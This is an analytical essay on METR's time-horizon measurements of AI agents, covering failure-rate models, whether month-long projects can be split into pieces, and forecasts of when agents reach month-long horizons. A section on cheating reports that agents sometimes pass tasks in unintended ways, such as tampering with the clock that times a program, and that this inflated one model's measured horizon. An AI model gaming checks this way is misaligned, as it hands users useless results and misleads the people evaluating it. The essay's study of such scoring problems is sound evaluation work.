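In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart. It put the horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Despite the words "at least", the horizon could be shorter than 16 hours, since the interval starts at 8.5. METR chose 16 hours because its task suite cannot reliably measure anything longer, and it now says so on the chart. The interval's upper end is lower than the one for Opus 4.6, an older model, which is another sign that the upper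 ends of these intervals mean little.

An agent that saturates the suite in this way could have a true horizon of 20 hours or 100, and METR would have trouble telling which. The chart could then fail to show either a slowdown or an acceleration. METR also doesn't test every model. In the summer of 2026, its chart had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

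The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite only looks exhausted because METR asks for 50% success. He calls this a low bar and says there is plenty of room left at 80%, and more at 95%. He has a good point about 80%. As Naam reads METR's chart, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, and the suite has many more tasks around that length than around the 50% horizon. An 80% horizon can therefore remain useful for longer than a 50% one. But the slope is hard to estimate when an agent fails few tasks, and this affects the 80% figure too. The room at 95% is of little practical use, for the same reasons that Opus 4.5's two-minute figure is untrustworthy.

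Some people have tried to estimate the horizons indirectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to an increase of about five ECI points. Naam describes a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who used an internal Anthropic index and concluded that the most powerful models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates are reasonable guesses, but they assume that the relationship between the index and the horizon continues into the range where METR couldn't measure horizons, so they can't confirm that the trend has continued.

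The direct solution is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Even these tasks would be shorter than a working week, and at the pace of recent years, the best agents would go from a 16-hour horizon to a 32-hour one in a few months.

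### How much depends on cheating

An agent cheats when it earns a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An agent asked to make a program faster, for example, might tamper with the clock that measures the program's speed. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change their scores.

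How METR scores cheating used to be a minor part of the calculation, but it became the most important part with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted every cheating run as a failure, 71 hours when it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when it counted every one as a success.

All three treatments are open to reasonable objections. Giving a pass to an agent that cheats credits it with work it didn't do. Giving it a fail may be too harsh, because it might have completed the task properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving the runs out would make the horizon too long if agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't do, because the remaining runs would be the easier ones.

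The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants to hand work to an agent, since a result obtained by cheating is useless or even harmful to them. 11.3 hours may be an underestimate for someone worried about what the model is capable of. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and two of them are far longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. It is also well over 167 hours, so someone who counted cheating as success could have announced in June 2026 that AI had passed the one-month mark, using the same runs that give 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring. Anyone who claims a month-long horizon should therefore explain how the testers scored cheating.

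### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 used much longer tasks, which raised the limit on the time horizons it could measure. Kinniment and colleagues present the results as evidence about how much publicly available models could speed up AI research and development, a narrower subject than software work in general. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

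The doubling time in the update is reportedly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between the January suite's two recent figures, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Differences of about 20 days don't show that progress has sped up or slowed down, because the January revision shifted the doubling time by more than that, and the November change to the suite was at least as ambitious. (Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original chart, but the figure was about seven months, for 2019 to 2025.)

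Adding longer tasks gives the curve failures to fit again, because agents fail some of them. But difficulty must also rise with human time in the same way as it does on the current tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* warns that it may not. A small improvement in ability would raise time horizons a lot if difficulty levelled off, as it does between two and 30 minutes, while real progress would barely raise them if difficulty rose more steeply.

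Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to check. The 3.6-month figure should therefore not be applied to such work. In the same week, OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed only 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

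## Whether a month of work is one long task or many short ones

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR's logistic curve describes this decline but doesn't explain it, and the explanation matters a lot for claims about months of work. If a long task is hard mainly because it offers more chances to make a mistake, an agent with a horizon of a few days might complete a month-long project by doing it in short pieces and checking each one. Splitting helps much less if the later work depends on what the agent can learn only by doing the earlier work.

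### A constant rate of failure

The simplest explanation is that every stretch of work carries some risk of a mistake from which the agent won't recover. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this risk is the same for every minute of human time. An agent would then have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does, and the half-life would be its 50% horizon:

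*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

As in METR's logistic formula, *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. How the task is divided makes no difference, so an hour-long task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

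*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in terms of steps. If a task has *n* independent steps and the agent fails each with probability *ε*, it completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. An agent that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon at any success rate. This would explain why METR found almost the same doubling time for 50% and 80% success.

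Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. He calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. METR's measured 80% horizons were usually shorter than the formula predicts, at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. Ord considered a quarter close enough, given the noise, but the gap was an early sign that success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate implies.

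The constant-rate and logistic curves match at the 50% horizon but differ widely for longer tasks. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives about a 6% chance of completing a 167-hour task. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.41, the value for Claude Opus 4.5, gives about a 30% chance.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for analysing survival times. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is:

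*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into a task, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found the consistency across models convincing and took 0.6 as typical for AI.

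For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the three curves give these chances of success:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| 20 hours | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 167 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |

A person with the same 40-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would have a 31% chance of completing the month-long task, compared with 20% for the agent. Hamilton takes the lower human *k* as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors. But it may be partly due to METR's human data combining people of different ability. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture makes the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

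METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range but differ at the ends, where there is little data. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

The constant rate does better on another set of problems. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from a website for computational mathematics. They took human time from the five fastest solvers of each problem, sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted a constant failure rate to each AI system's results. For the median system, the fit accounted for 92% of the variation between groups.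 For the strongest system, GPT-5.4, it gave a 50% horizon of 4.1 hours, compared with 4.3 from the logistic curve. But six points are few for judging a curve's shape. A Project Euler problem also usually depends on a single mathematical insight, after which there isn't much left to get wrong. So a constant failure rate can apparently fit the results well even when the problems aren't long chains of risky steps.

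Conversely, a constant failure rate can look like a falling one when easy and hard tasks are averaged together. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but half the tasks of each length are easy, with a half-life of 160 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours. It would complete about 45% of 40-hour tasks and 24% of 167-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, since a single constant rate that gave 45% at 40 hours would give only 4% at 167. In fact, the rate within each task stays the same, and nearly all the successes at 167 hours come from the easy tasks.

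In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, which moved the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem arises whenever an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, as is usually the case in METR's estimates. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate could then produce exactly the same logistic curve as tasks on which the failure rate rises during the task, so measuring the curve more accurately wouldn't show which kind of task produced it.

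Running an agent on the same task repeatedly can help show whether a long task is like a series of short ones. If the agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, its chance of passing a four-hour task twice in two runs equals its chance of passing an equally demanding eight-hour task once. Two four-hour passes are less likely than one eight-hour pass if the failure rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

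When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling rate. In the data from the original suite, the rate appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the January 2026 data, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that tasks of every length have the same mix of easy and hard work, and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. The paper is a preprint by one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and checked the results himself. It is stronger evidence that METR's curve doesn't show a falling rate than that the rate actually rises.

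### The argument for splitting projects up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. A one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, is hard to divide because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, though its parts still affect one another. A month-long project divides fairly well, and it may be fastest to have different people build different parts. Work that would take one person years can nearly always be broken up. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", much as a maths test with 100 questions is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each.

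If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and with good written records, no agent would need to know the whole project. Such a team might finish months of work before METR had measured a month-long horizon for any single agent. Consistency matters because an agent with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would fail half of its 80-hour tasks.

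In this kind of arrangement, agents could also do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would tolerate, because they cost less and can keep doing tedious work for much longer.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed rating a task by the calendar time a large team would need rather than the working time one person would need. The two have been similar on METR's tasks, which at the time took up to perhaps 20 hours. If team time is the better guide to difficulty, horizons measured in one person's time could grow much faster once they reach tasks long enough for a team to share.

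### What checking and retrying can do

Splitting a month of work into short tasks doesn't by itself make an agent likely to finish it. A work month is about 21 eight-hour tasks, and if an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, it will complete all 21 only about 11% of the time (0.9²¹).

If someone catches every failure and the agent gets one retry at each failed piece, a piece fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The whole project then succeeds about 81% of the time (0.99²¹). A second retry would raise this to 98%. On average, the agent would have to redo only about two of the 21 pieces.

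The 81% depends on the pieces being independent, on perfect checking, and on knowing how to divide the work so that 21 correct pieces make a correct whole. A retry's chance of success must also be independent of the earlier failure, and on METR's tasks it isn't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that an agent usually passes every run of a task or fails every run. The next table shows how much the result changes if retries succeed less often or the checker misses some failures.

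| Failures caught | Chance that a retry succeeds | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 81% |
| Four in five | 90% | 55% |
| All | 50% | 34% |
| Four in five | 50% | 27% |
| None | No retries | 11% |

The chance of success on the retry may be below 50% if the same agent starts again with the same instructions. An agent that is told what went wrong might do better.

The sums also assume the 90% success rate, and the horizon an agent needs to achieve it depends on how success falls with task length. With a constant failure rate, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 53 hours to complete nine in ten eight-hour tasks. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.41, it needs about 330 hours, or two work months. In that case, an agent would reach a month-long horizon before it could do month-long projects in eight-hour pieces with 90% reliability on each, which is the opposite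 of what the splitting argument predicts.

For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the result also depends on how failure is modeled. With perfect checking and one independent retry per piece, the agent would finish the month's work 70% of the time if its failure rate is constant, but 18% of the time if its success follows the logistic curve. On the logistic curve, splitting the work this way is worse than attempting the whole month at once, which would succeed 30% of the time.

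*On economics of a s i agents* argues against splitting a long task among several agents. If the failure rate falls during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high early rate, so splitting the task is worse than letting one agent retry. This would be a serious problem if the rate did fall, but METR's curve doesn't establish that. The curve could also be shallow because the suite mixes easy and hard tasks, in which case a fresh agent has no special disadvantage. But the pieces of a hard project might then all be hard, and the agent would tend to fail many of them together.

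### Work that resists division

A check at the end of a piece can catch only the errors the checker knows to look for. Suppose the third of the 21 pieces contains a poor design decision that passes every test and causes trouble only in the fifteenth. The agent may have to redo the third piece and the twelve after it, which make up 104 of the 168 hours of work. The 81% leaves out such cases because it assumes that the checker finds every error before the next piece begins.

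Cotra doubts that her argument fully works, partly because dividing the work is also a task. She guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without seeing the whole. That is about 330 hours, four times as long as the 80-hour tasks that the agents would be able to do.

People also learn things during a project that they don't write down. An agent that receives one piece of a project lacks that knowledge, much like the contractors who were much slower than METR's maintainers. Good records would supply some of it, but Cotra thinks even well-documented projects benefit a lot when everyone has an intuitive sense of the bigger picture.

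Research may depend on such knowledge even more. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that AI systems do well on Project Euler but had contributed less to research mathematics partly because research involves building up an intuition for a problem and returning to half-finished arguments over weeks or months. It can also require new definitions and tools before anyone can tackle the problem, so nobody could list the pieces of work at the start. These explanations are conjectures that their data do not test.

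The splitting argument applies best when the specification is clear and each part can be tested easily and reliably. Examples include translating a program into another language, running many similar experiments, and repairing hundreds of separate faults, as Claude did at Anthropic. The reply applies best when each result determines the next step, as in tracing an obscure fault through a complex system or working on an open mathematical problem, which is Cotra's candidate for a real year-long task. AI research includes both kinds of work, since a team can divide the runs of a planned experiment much more easily than the decision about what to try next.

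Much commercial software falls in between. One person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its stock management, but someone has to decide how the two fit together and revise the plan when the client's wishes change. Agents could plausibly do most of the building on such projects well before they can be trusted with the plan.

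## Extending the trend from hours to months

To turn a time horizon into a date, forecasters assume that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace. The wait for a longer horizon is then:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Going from 40 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/40), or about 2.1 doublings.

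The best public models had a time horizon of roughly 40 hours in September 2026, if press accounts of METR's November update are right. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. At the update's reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one month about seven months after September 2026, in April 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would get there after 14 months, in November 2027.

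Other assumptions move these dates a good deal:

| Horizon in September 2026 | Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | One work month, 50% success | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 17 hours | One work month, 50% success | 3.3 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| 92 hours | One work month, 50% success | 0.9 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
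| 40 hours | One work month, 80% success | 4.4 | December 2027 | March 2029 |
| 40 hours | Three work months, 50% success | 3.6 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 40 hours | Three work months, 80% success | 6.0 | June 2028 | February 2030 |

The starting values of 17 and 92 hours come from ErnestScribbler's hypothetical error in the human times. For 80% success, the calculation starts from a horizon of eight hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found. If the 50% horizon were instead 11 times the 80% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% dates would be another four to eight months later.

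Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, about twice as many as starting from 17 hours does. Chan and colleagues forecast that AI systems will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they don't give a success rate. At the faster pace, agents would complete three-month tasks 80% of the time by about mid-2028. At the slower pace, the 50% horizon would be only about two work months by then. Their date therefore depends on the faster, recent pace continuing if they mean fairly reliable work, but much less so if they mean an even chance of success.

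### Seven months or less than four

The seven-month doubling time comes from a line that Kwa and colleagues fitted to the leading models from 2019 to early 2025. Shorter figures come from fitting only the later models. On the January 2026 task suite, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. A line fitted to a shorter period shows a recent change sooner, but it is based on fewer models, so one unusual result can move it a lot.

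Two versions of GPT-4 show how much the starting point can affect the estimated doubling time. METR gives the March 2023 version a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6, so this measure shows almost no progress between them. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which gives a doubling time of about five months from the earlier GPT-4 and under four from the later one. METR fits its line to all the leading models, not just two, but starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 still leaves out those flat months.

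The last point on the chart, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Because the interval around the 12-hour estimate was so wide, Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. METR's November suite has longer tasks and reportedly still gives a short doubling time, which makes an artifact less likely.

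Another reason to start the line in 2024 doesn't depend on METR's data. Epoch AI found that several of four measures of AI capability sped up at about the time companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and rewards its successes. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

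For tasks like METR's, a doubling time of about four months or less is therefore the better description of progress since 2024.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Since early 2025, time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling time predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have given 3.3 hours by February 2026, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. By September 2026 it would have given between six and seven hours, about a sixth of the reported 40.

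Doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 34 hours by September 2026. That is only weak support for the faster pace, though, because METR already had the recent results when it estimated the 3.6 months.

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was too low for a similar reason. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the long-run pace would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went only a little higher because she wasn't sure progress had sped up. She put the chance of exceeding about 40 hours at one in five. If the press accounts are right, GPT-6 Astra reached that level with almost four months of the year left.

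Cotra had changed her mind long before that. In March, METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. That month she guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on such tasks by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. A horizon of 40 hours in September that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, so her new guess requires slightly faster growth than METR has reportedly found.

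Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days and projected 80% success on month-long tasks in four years, in 2029. With the later starting point and the 3.6-month doubling time, the date is December 2027. Redwood Research had little confidence in extending the trend for four years. It expected growth in computing power to slow towards the end of that period, but also thought horizons might begin to grow faster than exponentially.

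A forecast for a related measure was even further off. *Think Fast* estimates time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that these horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly every task in the suite, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, eight minutes, is above the seven-minute figure for 2028.

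AI 2027 instead predicted progress that was too fast. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. According to Naam, one of its charts showed that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, but the reported horizon is about a week. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. They were grading their own group's work, and the percentage depends on which predictions they count.

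The scenario was also faster than its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected at the time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

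So far, progress has been faster than the long-run average but slower than in a scenario with strong acceleration. But this record covers only about a year and a half, and most of these forecasts concern the same few models, so it provides much less evidence than you would expect from the number of forecasts.

### What could slow the trend down

The growth in horizons has depended on rapid growth in computing power, research staff and data. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) warns that these may grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. If Redwood Research is right that growth in computing power will start to slow around 2029, the slowdown would come too late to affect a one-month horizon in 2027, but it could greatly delay a horizon of several years.

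Reinforcement learning may slow down sooner. If it uses 1% of a company's training budget, the company can increase it tenfold by spending only 9% more in total. Once it uses half the budget, another tenfold increase would make the total five and a half times as large. If the fast growth since 2024 came from scaling up a cheap part of training, that growth can't continue in the same way once that part becomes expensive.

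Longer tasks are also harder to use for this kind of training. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when it takes a long time to find out, as with the choice of a new line of research. A month-long task is more likely to have both problems than a one-hour task. The model must also do far more work to produce each success or failure it can learn from.

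If the doubling time returned fully to seven months in September 2026, the one-month horizon at 50% success would slip only from April to November 2027. A slowdown delays targets that need many more doublings much more. For example, three-month tasks at 80% success would slip from mid-2028 to early 2030.

AI companies could also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown by the leading AI laboratories, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed with him. Most of the forecasts here assume no such slowdown.

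### What could speed it up

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured the improvement on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and included unreleased Anthropic models.

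*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the report, gives the underlying rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. But Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public version. Naam adds that Anthropic gained part of its speed by catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

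It also matters whether Anthropic's progress has become permanently faster or jumped once. After a single jump, horizons would be longer but would keep doubling at the old pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to take the chart's most important points on trust.

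### Reading horizons off a capability index

If a five-point gain in ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon, a model that scores ten points higher than another should have an 80% horizon about four times as long. If scores rise by 15 points a year, horizons double every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. At 29 points a year, they would double about every two months, and a 40-hour horizon would grow to a work month by January 2027.

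METR's November update reportedly found a doubling time of 3.6 months, longer than the two-month estimate. One possible reason is that METR's trend follows the best public models from any company, whereas the 29 points cover one company's models, including unreleased ones. Another is that the five-point rule comes from Epoch AI's index and may not hold for Anthropic's version. Until METR publishes horizons for Anthropic's unreleased models, the two-month figure is a guess.

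The conversion has had one modest success. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's index is close to the work week reported in press accounts of METR's update. But that estimate was for models just past the end of METR's old range, so it doesn't show that the conversion will still hold at several hundred hours.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, we need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. The ECI and the time horizon illustrate his point, since the same models improve roughly linearly on the first and exponentially on the second.

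His objection doesn't rule out forecasting a measured horizon, because a predicted doubling from 40 hours to 80 is a definite claim whether or not it represents as much progress as a doubling from four hours to eight. But the objection does weaken the case for expecting regular doublings. On METR's own tasks, difficulty is flat between two and 30 minutes, which is one sign that equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty.

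### Letting the pace change

A forecast can also let the doubling time change. In the next table, the horizon starts at 40 hours and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling is 10% shorter or 10% longer than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.0 months | 16 months |
| The same time | 7.4 months | 20 months |
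| 10% more time than the last | 7.8 months | 26 months |

The rows give almost the same date for a one-month horizon, because it is only about two doublings away. For a one-year horizon, which is nearly six doublings away, their dates are ten months apart.

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, since 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … adds up to 3.6/0.1. AI Futures Project argues that an infinite horizon makes sense, absurd as it sounds, because AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and no finite horizon could describe such a system. But the 36 months would be the same whether the present horizon were 40 minutes or 40 hours. Far enough out, a forecast like this depends almost entirely on how quickly the forecaster assumes the doublings shrink, and there is very little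 data on that.

AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts with METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for doublings that become easier at longer horizons. It runs many simulations with different values for these factors, some based on data and others on intuition. Its first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

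Forecasters have to decide what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo first chose an 80% horizon of three years, but reduced it to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In the same update, he shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements and partly because he changed his mind about the horizon required.

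By August, the group no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extend the trend in "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026 and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would need an uplift of about 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

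This avoids having to choose a horizon, but the starting value is much less certain than METR's measurements. Kokotajlo considered figures for the present uplift ranging from 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic employees.

### The latest medians, and what they are medians of

AI Futures Project's dates have moved a long way within a year:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
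|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this milestone's AI systems would rather fire all its human researchers than give the systems up, even if it could have the best researchers in the world instead. This is much harder to reach than a one-month horizon, which requires only an even chance of success on well-specified software tasks. Someone could therefore think the 2027 date for the researcher is wildly optimistic and still expect a one-month horizon that year.

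Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. They combine the 1.9-fold pace with METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November 2026.

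The group then forecast the new milestone in several ways. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations from its full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

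The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on recent data from a single company, much of it self-reported or redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Three months earlier, the model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the value that is now its main input. Either the model has a serious flaw or the input is faulty, and in both cases the model is a poor basis for naming a month.

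All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. On that assumption, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only one possibility.

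Some forecasts are much slower, including some from the same group. In August, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. AI Futures Project also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Those academics answered before the fast growth of 2024 to 2026, and they were forecasting a far broader milestone than a month of software work.

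## Whether passing a test means the work is usable

The forecasts of a one-month horizon all extrapolate from success rates on tasks that a program scores. An employer who gives an agent a month of work also needs the code to fit the rest of the product, or the report to answer the client's question, and needs somebody to be willing to sign off on the result.

### What the tests leave out

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work, and Witkin uses them to argue against the time horizon. A program must be able to score every task, so the tasks are less open-ended and need fewer value judgments. No task involves coordinating or competing with another agent. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes heavily. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

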